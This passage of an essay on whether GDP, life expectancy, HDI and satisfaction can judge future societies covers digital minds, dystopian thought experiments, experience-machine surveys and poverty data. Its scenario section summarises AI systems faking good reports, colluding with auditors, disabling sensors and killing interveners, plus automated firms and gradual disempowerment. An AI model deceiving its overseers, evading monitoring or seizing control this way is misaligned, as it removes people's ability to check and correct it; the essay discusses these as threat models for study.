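Copying widens the range further. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) describes a firm that sends one em on holiday every day, makes a thousand copies of it each morning, and deletes the copies after they have worked for 24 hours. Over a century, the firm would create about 36.5 million copies. If each copy is a separate person, life expectancy in this group is about one day. Hanson expects ems to regard such a copy as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember, and on that view life expectancy is a hundred years.

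Minds that people can pause, slow down or speed up also separate time on the calendar from time experienced.

| Life | Years on the calendar | Years experienced |
|---|---|---|
| A human who lives to 82 | 82 | 82 |
| A human who lives for 82 years and spends 58 in storage | 140 | 82 |
| A digital mind that runs at a thousandth of human speed | 1,000 | 1 |
| A digital mind that runs at a thousand times human speed | 1 | 1,000 |

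The planner could deliver the forecast life expectancy of 140 by storing everyone for 58 years, without giving anyone an extra day of experience. *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) reports Hanson's middle estimate that the slowest ems would run at a ten-billionth of human speed. A mind that had run at that speed since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year. Grace writes that at such speeds "immortality looks a lot like dying". Shulman and Bostrom propose measuring longer life in experienced time, which would solve this problem but would not settle whether the firm's copies are separate people.

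QALYs have a different weakness, because their scale ends at full health. Suppose new treatments give people sharper senses and tireless bodies, and people say that ten years in this condition are as good as twelve in what doctors now call full health. By the time trade-off method, the condition deserves a weight of 1.2. Statisticians could respond in three ways:

- They could keep the limit of 1 and miss the improvement, much as the Human Development Index ignores income above its cap.
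- They could give the new condition a weight of 1. An ordinary healthy person's weight would then fall to 0.83, though nothing about that person had changed. A drug that gave them ten more years would be worth 8.3 QALYs instead of 10.
- They could allow weights above 1. Saving an enhanced person's life would then count for more than saving anyone else's.

The last option becomes more troubling if minds can differ greatly. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that engineers might build digital minds whose pleasures are as good as the worst torments are bad. If the QALY scale had no upper limit, a health service that maximized QALYs might spend its entire budget on these minds.

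### Satisfaction reported by altered minds

Humans already change how they use satisfaction scales, but so far only humans have answered them. Their scores are informative partly because human wants are varied and hard to meet, so a high score suggests that someone's health, work and relationships are going reasonably well. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a designer could give a digital mind wants that are trivially easy to meet, such as wanting at least fourteen stars to exist or wanting someone to press a certain red button at least once. Such a mind could truthfully report a 10 for as long as it existed, and we could learn nothing from the score about the rest of its life.

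Some theories of well-being don't count desires as pointless as these. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a designer could instead make minds that desire love, knowledge and achievement, then satisfy those desires in virtual reality using few resources. If a survey added questions about purpose and friendship, these minds would probably score high on those too.

Altered memories can make a survey misleading even when the respondents want ordinary things. Each copy at the firm remembers a life of constant holidays, so in the morning it could sincerely report a satisfaction score of 9. Yet more than 99.9% of the firm's ems are working at any moment, and the firm will delete them at the end of the shift. The firm's average satisfaction would reflect the holidays of a single em, though it would appear to describe a thousand workers.

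### Measures that might survive

One reply is that some measures, most plausibly involuntary death and severe pain, assume so little that they would keep their meaning after almost any change. This reply is strong for biological humans, because new tastes and a ninefold rise in GDP would not change what it means to kill someone against their will or to leave them in agony. Severe pain is also bad in itself, so it indicates a bad life more directly than most measures do. Shulman and Bostrom observe that many ethical views give great importance to avoiding extreme misery, including views that disagree about how much of the world's resources digital minds should get.

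The number of involuntary deaths is a less reliable indicator once firms can copy minds. A firm could end its copied workers every night, and the copies may all remember agreeing to this. Slate Star Codex notes that the ems (brain emulations) who volunteer for such work would be the ones who do not mind, and that the economy would leave the others behind. Competition would therefore fill the population with minds whose deaths count as voluntary. If 800 billion such workers were ended every night, statisticians could report 800 billion deaths a day or no involuntary deaths. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that dying so young, when one could have lived for a long time, may still be a serious deprivation.

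Severe pain keeps more of its meaning as an indicator, but somebody has to detect it. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts about computer systems capable of subjective experience. Assuming that the first such system is an AI created by 2040, the median forecast was that within five years these systems could together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans. The experts disagreed on whether that welfare would be positive, and some worried about intense suffering during training. The experts also expected a minority of conscious systems to deny consistently that they had any experiences, and a pain survey would miss those systems. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider digital minds likely or important.

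Measures of pain and involuntary death also cover only a small part of life. Hanson's ems need not suffer pain, sickness or unexpected death, but they might work twelve hours a day for little more than the cost of their hardware. Hanson thinks most of them would be glad to exist, so this is not clearly a bad world. But a reviewer who used only these two measures could not distinguish it from one where everyone was equally safe and free to spend the day as they liked. The commission could still use both measures to reject plans, as long as it decided before the vote whose pain and whose deaths would count.

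## Scenarios and thought experiments about futures that score well and seem wrong

Novelists, philosophers and AI researchers have imagined societies that would look excellent in official statistics but that most readers would refuse to live in. A reviewer can test a set of indicators against these futures by asking whether any of the indicators would have ruled them out.

### Contented people, or no people

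Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) describes a world government that grows people in bottles and fits them to their work. Technicians stunt lower-caste embryos by limiting their oxygen, and recorded voices repeat slogans to sleeping children. Life satisfaction would be high, since adults like their jobs, have no families to worry about and take a drug called soma when anything upsets them. GDP would also be high, since the government keeps up demand by training lower-caste babies to dislike flowers, which are free to enjoy, and to love country sports that need elaborate equipment.

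Short lives would lower the score of Huxley's society. His characters stay youthful until about sixty and then die quickly, some twenty years earlier than people in rich countries today. The society's HDI could still reach 0.85, a "very high" score, if income and schooling were at the top of their scales. A planner with better medicine could lengthen these lives without changing anything else that readers object to.

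Robert Nozick's experience machine, introduced in 1974, replaces people's surroundings without changing their desires. It stimulates the brain of someone floating in a tank so that they feel they are writing a great novel or making a friend. In the 1989 version, which Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reproduces, people plug in for life and do not remember doing so. Friendly aliens provide machines for everyone, so nobody has to stay outside to help others. A survey of people in the machines would find very high satisfaction. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in, and concluded that they want more from life than pleasant experiences.

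Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), imagines a future with no conscious beings in it. Digital minds compete for work, and their owners cut whatever does not raise output, such as play. Firms then find that standard modules for each task are cheaper than whole minds, and firms that keep whole minds lose business. If consciousness depends on something the modules lack, it disappears without anyone deciding to end it. The economy continues to invent and build, and Bostrom calls the result "a Disneyland without children". GDP would be enormous, but the other indicators could not be calculated because they are averages over people's lives.

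It might be hard to tell that this had happened. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results* for 2020, 39% of the philosophers who answered leaned towards the view that some future AI systems would be conscious, and 27% leaned against it.

### A world without bad reports

In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, Christiano (2021) turned his 2019 argument about measurable goals into a narrative. AI systems begin by running factories, choosing investments and designing drones, and people can still follow what they do. Soon people cannot tell why one robot design is better than another, so they judge by results. Shareholders get paid, customers like the products and American cities stay safe in war games.

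Some of these results turn out to be fake. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that does not exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city because they can corrupt the signals coming out of it. People sensibly respond by penalizing any system whose good news later proves false, auditing the auditors, and adding more cameras. These fixes work for a long time, and people become "healthier and happier in every way they can measure".

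The systems, however, have learned to prevent bad reports. While people understood the world, this was nearly the same as preventing bad events, because little could go badly wrong without someone noticing. As machines build more of the factories, networks and sensors, more bad events can happen unnoticed. AI watchdogs can produce a frightening story about anything, and people can no longer tell which stories are true. No country can stop to investigate without falling behind its military rivals. Finally, machines disable the sensors, replace the data with images of perfect news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene, without any of this appearing in a report.

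Forecasts would predict any catastrophe that was going to show up on camera, and people would prevent it, so only a catastrophe that the cameras would miss could happen. More sensors do not solve this, because people can improve them only by anticipating new kinds of trouble, and they think too slowly to keep up.

Christiano does not present this as the most likely future. In his scenario, alignment is harder, society is more competent and the outcome is worse than he expects. He suspects that a real society would fall into obvious disorder much earlier, with AI systems openly committing fraud and theft. That disorder would probably show up in ordinary statistics.

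### The production web

Christiano's story still has people who try to supervise the whole system. In Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, competition between companies does most of the damage:

1. Software that recommends business decisions becomes good enough to replace managers, and companies that do not use it fall behind.
2. Highly automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing trade with each other until they need nothing from outside companies. They replace their remaining workers, who receive generous retirement packages.
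3. These companies, which Critch calls the production web, sell people a wealth of goods at very low prices. Regulators struggle to work out how.
4. Some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their GDP booms. Stricter countries follow or lose influence.
5. Board members begin to wonder whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. But competition law judges harm by the effect on consumers, who are getting cheap goods.
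6. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals are harmful, people depend on them for basic needs and cannot shut them down. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not.

Critch tells the story three times. In one version engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another the banks automate instead of being bypassed. All three versions end the same way because the pressure to produce is the same in each. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which keeps going if one member wanders off, so correcting a single company or AI system might change little.

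The last step is the least convincing. A company that served its shareholders' interests would not destroy the air they breathe, so the story works only if the software has goals the owners never intended or the owners cannot agree to stop. A dashboard that covered natural resources would also show farmland and water running out before people died, though by then the companies might be too well defended to stop.

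Each company adopts software that improves its results, and each government changes a few rules, so there is also no single plan for a commission to reject. A reviewer could approve every step on good evidence without ever voting on where the steps were leading.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of society without any AI system seizing power. They think economies and governments have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to function. About 60% of American GDP pays for labour, and about 70% is consumer spending. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. Even harmful ideas need living people to spread them, which limits how destructive the ideas can be.

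AI removes this dependence in stages. Companies replace workers to keep up with competitors, and wages become a small share of income. Governments funded by taxes on AI profits have less reason to educate citizens or listen to them, much as some oil states depend little on their taxpayers. Automated security forces do not refuse orders. AI systems also write more of the news and entertainment that shape people's opinions.

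Trying to correct one part of this can weaken another. Suppose voters get the government to share out the wealth AI creates. People stay comfortable, but they rely for their income on a government that no longer needs them. If voters instead ask the government to protect them from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they read.

Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment. In it, people may be richer than ever, crime falls, public services improve and human art may flourish. They compare this to the situation of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have new tools and wider audiences but little influence over the states around them. A growing share of the economy goes into computing for purposes unrelated to people. In the harsher outcome, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and some people cannot afford necessities even though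 the economy is booming.

GDP growth used to go along with demand for people's work, which gave them bargaining power. Here, GDP keeps growing without that demand. Ghost GDP would be visible in household spending data, but in the milder outcome households can go on spending freely.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and how much of the most popular content comes from people. The commission could ask for forecasts of all three. They would give better warning than GDP, but a planner could make the corporate-decision figure look better by having a person sign every decision.

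### How the six futures would score

The scores in this table are rough judgements, since none of the scenarios includes full statistics.

| Future | GDP | Life expectancy | HDI | Life satisfaction | What seems to be missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Brave New World* | High | About 60 | At most 0.85 | High | Control, variety, fair shares, people outside the count |
| Experience machines for everyone | Unclear, since people need to buy little else | High if the machines keep bodies healthy | Unclear, since schooling is simulated | Close to 10 | Truth, control |
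| Bostrom's society | Enormous | Undefined | Undefined | Nobody to ask | Consciousness |
| Christiano's story, before the collapse | Booming | High | High | High | Truth, control |
| Production web, before resources run out | Booming | High | High | Probably high | Control |
| Gradual disempowerment, milder outcome | Growing fast | High | High | Probably high | Control |

Indicators that miss unfair distribution or leave people out are the easiest to fix. In *Brave New World*, averages hide the stunting of the lower castes, and satisfaction surveys would miss it too because the lower castes are content. Figures on health and ability by caste would show it. Huxley's government also keeps some people on a fenced reservation, where they grow old and fall ill, and sends misfits to islands. A census of everyone would include both groups.

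Variety is harder to measure. In Huxley's *Brave New World*, hatcheries produce up to 96 identical twins from one egg, and a statistician could count them. But a society can also become uniform in its ideas, and people haven't agreed on how much variety is enough.

Control over one's life is missing from five of the six futures. Researchers can ask about it in surveys, but people who have never wanted to change anything important may sincerely say that they have plenty of control. Truth is similarly hard to measure, because people cannot report which of their beliefs are false. There is no accepted test for consciousness.

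### Offering people the machine

Readers may feel that something is missing from these futures only because they are used to their own lives. Researchers have tested this mainly with the experience machine.

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2014), Weijers gave Nozick's version of the scenario to 79 first-year students in New Zealand, and 84% chose reality. One explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Felipe De Brigard tested this explanation in 2010 by telling students that they were already in a machine and asking whether they wanted to leave.

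Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine, and he must now choose one permanently. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) tested American online workers with scenarios that varied what had happened to their families.

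| Study | Version | Participants | Favoured the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Brigard (2010) | Leave the machine for a maximum-security prison | 24 | 87% |
| De Brigard (2010) | Leave the machine for life as a rich artist in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Weijers (2014) | Nozick's version | 79 | 16% |
| Weijers (2014) | Boris, happier in the machine | About 80 | 55% |
| Rowland | Boris, equally happy either way | 81 | 10% |
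| Weijers (2018) | Updated version of Nozick's choice | 140 | 42% |
| Weijers (2018) | The same, but family and friends have entered their own machines | 101 | 68% |
| PhilPeople (2020) | "Would you enter?" | 1,642 philosophers | 13% |

De Brigard's results are often cited as evidence of status quo bias. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that only 13% chose reality when they imagined already being in the machine, but that figure comes from the version where their real life was in prison, and most people would avoid prison under any theory of well-being. The even split in the Monaco version, where their real life was luxurious, is better evidence. If people cared greatly about reality, more of them should have chosen that life. However, leaving the machine would also have meant losing everyone they knew, and each group had only 24 students.

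The rise from 16% to 55% in Weijers's experiments also has several causes. Rewording the scenario to remove distractions added 16 percentage points, having people choose for a stranger added 12, and giving the stranger a past in both worlds added another 12. Only the last change directly removed the status quo, though people may also feel less attached to a stranger's present life than to their own.

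Relationships seem to matter at least as much. Support for the machine rose by 26 points when family and friends had already entered their own machines, even though participants would only meet simulated versions of them. Part of the apparent preference for reality may be a wish to stay with particular people.

Some participants also rejected the premise. About a third of those who refused the machine in Weijers's 2014 study gave reasons such as fear that it would break down, although the scenario ruled this out. Philosophers seem no better at accepting the premise. In a study by Guido Löhr, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality showed such failures of imagination, compared with 39% of the non-philosophers who chose it.

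The technology of the experience machine itself puts some people off. In *Nozick's experience machine* (Hindriks and Douven, 2018), 29% of participants chose pleasure when offered the machine, and 53% did when offered an experience pill. But the pill changes how people feel without cutting them off from the world, so this difference is weak evidence about whether they value reality.

Rowland's result is the hardest to explain as bias. When Boris would be equally happy in either life and was certain to face a change, 73 of 81 people chose real life for him. The survey did not let them answer that the two lives were equally good, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a severe flaw. Rowland replies that participants also explained their choices, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference.

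Together, the surveys suggest that most people value both happiness and reality and will trade one for the other. In *What You Don't Know May Hurt You*, Arrieta Zefferino had participants make choices for others whose beliefs differed from the facts, and found a similar mixture. 42% treated welfare as independent of beliefs, 22% treated it as a matter of beliefs alone, and 29% cared about both the beliefs and the facts.

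Neth's condition of Actual Balance depends on whether anything could make up for losing an unmeasured good such as truth. The 55% who chose the machine for Boris apparently thought that enough happiness could make up for one person losing touch with reality, but they might answer differently about a whole country.

### The case for the comfortable futures

Hedonists hold that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person living it. Bramble, in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, bases this view on the principle that something can benefit or harm a being only if it affects that being's experience. A person in an experience machine has the same experiences as a successful novelist with real friends. If nothing ever feels worse to the person in the machine, a hedonist can fairly ask how they are worse off.

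Hedonists can also say that the rest of us feel uneasy because we imagine the experience machine from outside, where we would have to abandon our families and trust a strange device. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, attributes much of the reluctance to enter it to status quo bias and risk aversion, and notes that people already find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

The same reply applies to Huxley. His citizens would not want to trade places with us, and they find family life as disgusting as readers find the hatcheries. A commission in 1700 that was shown life today might have rejected it for its lack of piety, its divorces and its crowded cities of strangers, and few people now would agree with that decision. On this view, a plan that makes people healthy and happy deserves approval, and a reviewer who rejects it because of a vague feeling is putting prejudice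 ahead of other people's happiness.

Preference theorists, who judge a life by whether people get what they want, reach some of the same conclusions. They can say that the machine would be bad for people who want a real life but good for the minority who would choose to enter. Many people don't want to run companies or governments, so they might lose nothing they care about in the milder form of gradual disempowerment. Huxley's government shapes its citizens' desires, but parents, schools and advertisers shape people's desires too.

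Neither theory defends all six futures. Bostrom's society contains no pleasure and perhaps no desires, and the stories by Christiano and Critch end in death or powerlessness. Hedonists also have a practical reason to worry about disempowerment, because people who have lost their influence may be comfortable today but cannot do much if the comfort stops.

The hedonist reply is a good reason not to rely on unease alone. It is less convincing against Rowland's version, where people can choose reality without losing any happiness. One answer is that people choose reality there just in case it matters. Another, from the philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, is that people favour real lives because such lives do more good for others. Both are plausible, but most of Rowland's participants said that reality mattered in itself. Inglis (2021) likewise argues, in *The Universal pure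 pleasure machine*, that even if most people choose a modified machine, that does not show that most are open to hedonism.

Preference theorists face the same problem that changing tastes raised for GDP. A plan can score well on satisfaction by producing people who like it, and the scores do not show how those people came to want what they have.

### Good futures with poor scores

Indicators can also make a good future look bad. Suppose people in the commission's country decide to work half as much and spend the extra time on friends, music and the outdoors. If output per hour stays the same, GDP per person falls from $50,000 to $25,000. The HDI falls from 0.923 to 0.887, even with no change in health or schooling. A reviewer who saw only these figures would think the country had suffered a disaster.

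Jones and Klenow's welfare measure would do better, because it counts leisure. But it also can't distinguish, on its own, between people who chose shorter hours and people who could not find more work. And people don't always enjoy leisure. In *Brave New World*, the government tries a four-hour working day in Ireland, which leads to unrest and greater use of soma, so it keeps everyone at work for longer. The commission would have to ask people whether they liked their free time, which life satisfaction surveys do quite well.

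Measured indicators would be less reliable in the future described in *What Success Might Look Like*, where people stay in charge of superintelligent AI. Everyone is safe and prosperous, but a large part of the population is deeply unhappy about AI and wishes none of it had happened. Average satisfaction there could easily be lower than in Huxley's *Brave New World*. The essay presents this future as a realistic target, and many readers would prefer it to Huxley's because people can still change course.

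The essay also defends judging AI by familiar results. Consumers can tell when an appliance is broken without being able to explain how it works. People could likewise ignore how an AI system achieves something and check its effects on the parts of the world they recognize. This is reasonable as long as the checks can be trusted. The essay relies on other AI systems to catch any that deceive people, but that safeguard fails in Christiano's story.

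### What an imagined future can prove

One clear example is enough to show that a set of indicators is insufficient. If a society could have high GDP, long lives, a high HDI and high satisfaction and still be bad, then high scores on those four indicators don't guarantee a good society. The example has to be possible, though it need not be likely, and people have to agree that it is bad. This need for agreement is why the hedonist reply matters much more for the experience machine than for Christiano's ending.

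A story cannot show how often plans with good scores turn out this way. Vivid details make a future easier to believe but less likely, because each one also has to come true. Critch's three versions partly avoid this problem, since they show which details the ending does not depend on. They still share the assumption that nobody manages to slow the competition.

Jedlička (2026) makes this kind of objection to gradual disempowerment scenarios in *Why do we need social singularity*. He argues that they contain feedback that worsens the problem but none that restrains it, and that they show societies sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. In the past, people have organized against technologies, fought over them and changed how they developed.

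The criticism is slightly too strong, because Kulveit and colleagues discuss people using the state to protect themselves and why this might fail. But they give little attention to open conflict. Jedlička thinks the expectation of advanced AI could cause major upheaval before the technology arrives. Strikes and unrest on that scale would probably lower both GDP and life satisfaction, so the path to disempowerment might not score well.

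## Comparing indicators with intuition as judges of progress

Readers who reject Huxley's world are trusting their sense that it is wrong. In 1721 many people in Boston had an equally strong sense that inoculation was wrong. During a smallpox epidemic, the doctor Zabdiel Boylston put matter from smallpox sores into cuts in healthy people's skin, which usually gave them a milder illness and made them immune. Most other doctors were appalled, and somebody threw a bomb into the house of the minister who had promoted inoculation. But the death counts supported Boylston, as about 14% of the people who caught smallpox naturally died, compared with about 2% of those he inoculated.

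A commission that sets its indicators aside would have to judge mostly by its members' intuitions, meaning their sense of whether a future is good or bad without calculating it. The best argument for indicators is that intuition has a poor record.

### Impressions of the wider world

Gapminder (2017), a Swedish foundation that promotes the use of statistics, had polling companies ask about 12,000 people in 14 rich countries 12 questions about the state of the world. Each question had three possible answers, so random guessing would have given an average of 4 right answers, but the actual average was 2.2. About 15% of people got every question wrong, compared with fewer than 1% expected from guessing. Only 7% knew that about 60% of girls in low-income countries finish primary school, according to Gapminder's *Fact Question 1*. HumanProgress reports that 95% of Americans did not know that the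 share of people in extreme poverty had almost halved in twenty years. Gapminder (2020) later asked people in four Nordic countries 18 questions, and the national averages were between 3.1 and 3.4 right answers, compared with 6 expected from guessing.

Gapminder left a thirteenth question, about climate forecasts, out of the 2017 results because 87% of people got it right. Including it would raise the average to about 3.1 out of 13, still below the 4.3 expected from guessing. Most of the right answers were the more hopeful ones, so general pessimism could explain many of the mistakes. Because the right answers are themselves indicators, the tests show only that people are badly informed about indicators, and the same people might still accurately judge a society they know well.

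Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023), in *The illusion of moral decline*, studied a more evaluative belief. They collected 177 survey questions about whether other people's morals had changed, which pollsters had put to a total of 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84% of the questions, most respondents said that morals had declined. The same was true of 86% of the 58 questions put to 354,120 people in 59 other countries.

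If morals had been declining for seventy years, people's reports of how others were behaving at the time should have grown steadily worse. Mastroianni and Gilbert checked this with 107 questions that surveys had asked about 4.5 million Americans and repeated at least ten years apart, such as whether people had been treated with respect the day before or had recently been mugged. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3% of the variation in answers.

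In another experiment, 387 Americans rated how kind, honest, nice and good people were at different times, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Time | Average rating |
|---|---|
| 40 years before the participant's birth | 5.05 |
| 20 years before birth | 5.14 |
| Year of birth | 5.13 |
| When the participant was 20 | 4.96 |
| 2021 | 4.27 |

Participants of all ages seemed to think the decline had begun around the time they were born. Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that people hear mostly bad news about strangers and forget bad events faster than good ones. In line with this, participants in a separate experiment thought that people they had known for years had become kinder.

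Mastroianni and Gilbert left out topics on which Americans disagree morally, such as churchgoing, so their results give someone who considers the decline of religion a moral loss no reason to change their mind. But the commission's members should worry about their intuitions, because they would be judging millions of strangers from a few striking descriptions. Their intuitions would probably be more reliable about familiar things, such as what it would be like to see their own parents once a year.

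### Formulas against experts

Psychologists have also compared formulas with the judgement of trained experts. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies in which both had predicted outcomes such as whether a patient would recover or a student would pass. The experts were clearly more accurate in at most one. In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), Grove and colleagues analyzed 136 studies of health and behaviour. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were similarly accurate. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average.

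More experienced experts did no better against the formulas, and experts did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person they were judging. A planner that offered the commission vivid conversations with simulated future citizens might therefore make the commission's judgement worse.

Formulas do well under conditions that the commission's plan does not meet. In one of the earliest examples, a 1928 study, the sociologist Ernest Burgess used the records of 3,000 men paroled in Illinois to predict who would violate parole.

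| Condition | Parole in Illinois | The commission's plan |
|---|---|---|
| A known outcome | Officials recorded who broke the terms | Nobody can record directly whether lives are good |
| Many past cases | 3,000 men | No society like the planned one |
| A stable relation | The next year's parolees resembled the last year's | The plan changes how people live and what they want |

This does not make intuition a better guide to the plan. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that it needs much the same conditions. Experts develop reliable intuitions when their surroundings are regular and they can learn from the results of their judgements. Unlike a chess player, the commission has neither advantage. Based on this research, it has good reason to distrust its intuitions about the plan,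 but much less reason to trust a formula.

Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that formulas often beat experts, even when the formulas give every factor equal weight. People were good at choosing which factors to consider but bad at combining them. A fixed rule could therefore combine the factors the commission chooses, but it would not help with the commission's main difficulty, which is knowing what will matter in a society it does not understand.

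### When growth and health disagreed

Indicators also have a mixed record, partly because they can contradict each other. In early industrial Britain, output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12%, according to Robert Allen's *Engels' Pause* (2009). In 1998 Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated that life expectancy in the large cities outside London fell from about 35 years in the 1820s to 29 in the 1830s. In the United States, the average height of native-born white men fell by about 4 centimetres in the 50 years after 1830, even though output per head grew. Height indicates living conditions because children who are hungry or often ill grow less.

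Some of the apparent fall in height may not be real. Historians get many of their height figures from army records, and Bodenhorn, Guinnane and Mroz argued in 2017 that taller men may have stopped enlisting as civilian jobs improved. The figures for city deaths do not have this problem.

Health figures came closer than output to the later judgment of how people in Manchester fared in the 1830s. Reformers used death rates to argue for sewers and clean water, and few people today would defend the slums by pointing to output. Over a century, output looks like a better guide, because wages and life expectancy eventually rose far above their old levels. But conditions stayed bad for decades. A commission could similarly approve a thirty-year plan based on correct growth forecasts, and most of the adults who voted for it might never see the benefits.

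*Deaths of Despair and the Future of Capitalism* (2020), by Anne Case and Angus Deaton, describes a more recent case in the United States, where deaths from suicide, drug overdoses and alcoholic liver disease rose from about 65,000 in 1995 to 158,000 in 2018. Neither real GDP per person nor life expectancy revealed the problem quickly. GDP per person grew by roughly 40% over the same period, and life expectancy kept rising until 2014 because fewer people died of other causes. Splitting deaths by cause and education revealed the problem, because the increase was concentrated among people without a university degree.

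Politicians of both main parties later treated the overdoses as a national emergency, so here too the deaths matched people's later judgment better than GDP did. It is less certain how far the deaths reflect despair. Other economists put more of the blame on the supply of dangerous opioids, and if they are right, the deaths are weaker evidence of how most Americans' lives were going.

In both countries, people could tell which indicator to trust because they already knew that early death is bad. If two unfamiliar indicators conflicted about the commission's plan, the commission's members would have no such knowledge to guide them.

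### The dispute over global poverty

Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* (2018) uses dozens of charts to argue that life has greatly improved since the eighteenth century. In January 2019 Bill Gates shared a set of similar charts, including one by Max Roser, the founder of Our World in Data, that showed extreme poverty falling steeply since 1820. The anthropologist Jason Hickel attacked that chart in the *Guardian*, and Pinker replied in an email published in Why Evolution Is True's *Is the world really getting poorer?* (2019).

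Hickel objects in *A letter to Steven Pinker (and Bill Gates, for that matter)* that the chart joins two different measures. It uses household surveys from 1981 onward and, as Our World in Data's *Share of population living in extreme poverty* (2023) confirms, estimates based on reconstructions of GDP and inequality for earlier years. Hickel argues that these reconstructions miss much of what people got from forests, rivers and common land. If a colonial government drove a family off its land and into a mine, the family's recorded income might rise while its life got worse.

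Hickel also considers the poverty line of $1.90 a day far too low. He prefers $7.40, which one researcher links to a normal life expectancy. Pinker had written that the trend is the same wherever people put the line. Hickel replied that at the higher line, the share of people in poverty falls much more slowly and the number of poor people rises.

In *Global extreme poverty*, Moatsos estimates what a basic diet, housing, clothing and heating would have cost in each country and year, rather than using a single poverty line. The table compares his results with those of other poverty measures. The last row follows from Hickel's figures.

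| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share unable to afford basic needs | 76% in 1820 | 10% in 2018 |
| Number unable to afford basic needs | 757 million in 1820 | 764 million in 2018 |
| Number below $3 a day | 2.3 billion in 1990 | 0.8 billion in 2025 |
| Share below $7.40 a day | 71% in 1981 | 58% in 2013 |
| Number below $7.40 a day | 3.2 billion in 1981 | 4.2 billion in 2013 |
| Number above $7.40 a day | About 1.3 billion in 1981 | About 3.0 billion in 2013 |

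Pinker's argument is stronger for recent decades. The share of people in poverty fell on both lines, and Hickel accepts that life expectancy, child mortality and education have improved. In a later reply in Resilience, he denied ever saying that poor people were getting poorer. His doubts about the nineteenth century are harder to answer. Moatsos gives the poverty estimates for 1820 and 1870 his lowest quality rating in every region, and his direct price data begin only in 1924.

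Better data would not settle whether the last two rows of the table describe progress, because choosing between the measures requires a judgment about what counts as progress. The number of people below the poverty line rose by about a billion, and the number above it rose by 1.7 billion. Hickel thinks that what matters to poor people is how many of them there are. Others care more about a newborn's chance of escaping poverty, which improved.

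Roser now argues for using several poverty lines at once. In Our World in Data's *The end of progress against extreme poverty?* (2025), he writes that a very low line is needed to see whether growth is reaching the poorest people. On present trends, the number of people below that line, $3 a day, will start rising after 2030, because most of them now live in countries whose economies are not growing. Someone with only a general impression that the world is improving or getting worse would probably miss this change.

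### Judging all of history

Pinker's charts mostly cover the last few centuries. In *Has Life Gotten Better?*, the first essay in a series, Holden Karnofsky asks whether life has improved over all of human history. He prefers systematic data to diaries and historians' descriptions because he expects readers to interpret those through their existing worldviews. He lists 16 things that matter for the quality of life, from hunger and violence to friendship and meaning, and looks for evidence on each.

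*Was life better in hunter-gatherer times?* compares life before farming with life in rich countries today. *Did life get better during the pre-industrial era?* covers about 10,000 BCE to 1800, and *Has life gotten better?: the post-industrial era* covers the time since.

| Period | Karnofsky's conclusion | Main evidence | Topics marked "unknown", out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before farming | Worse than rich countries today | Over a third of children died before age 10; people were shorter and violence was more common | 9 |
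| 10,000 BCE to 1800 | Probably worse at first, then unclear | Incomes rose, but height and child mortality stayed about the same | 8 |
| Since 1800 | Much better | Less poverty, hunger and child death; more schooling | 3 |

The middle period is the most useful for the commission. Karnofsky thinks farming made life worse for the average person by spreading slavery and rigid hierarchy, even though it supported far more people. Technology then advanced and incomes rose for thousands of years with no clear benefit to health. He concludes that people should be less confident that more knowledge and power will keep making life better, since the evidence for this comes mostly from the past two centuries.

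Even for those centuries, he found no good data on romantic relationships, job satisfaction or meaning. Drug deaths are among the few measures that got worse. He also leaves animals out of his main charts, although he calls factory farming "a massive negative development". Including animals might reverse his conclusion about the period with the best statistics.

### How people choose and check indicators

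To summarize history in one chart, Karnofsky mostly used the logarithm of world income per person. He explains in a footnote that this was a good first attempt because it matched his intuitions, except for the time before farming, which he thought had been better than its low incomes suggested. He therefore estimated that 75% of people then had lived in nomadic, fairly equal groups, and treated this way of life as worth a fourfold increase in income. He calls the adjustment somewhat arbitrary, and says he kept the resulting quality of life well below today's because he already believed it was.

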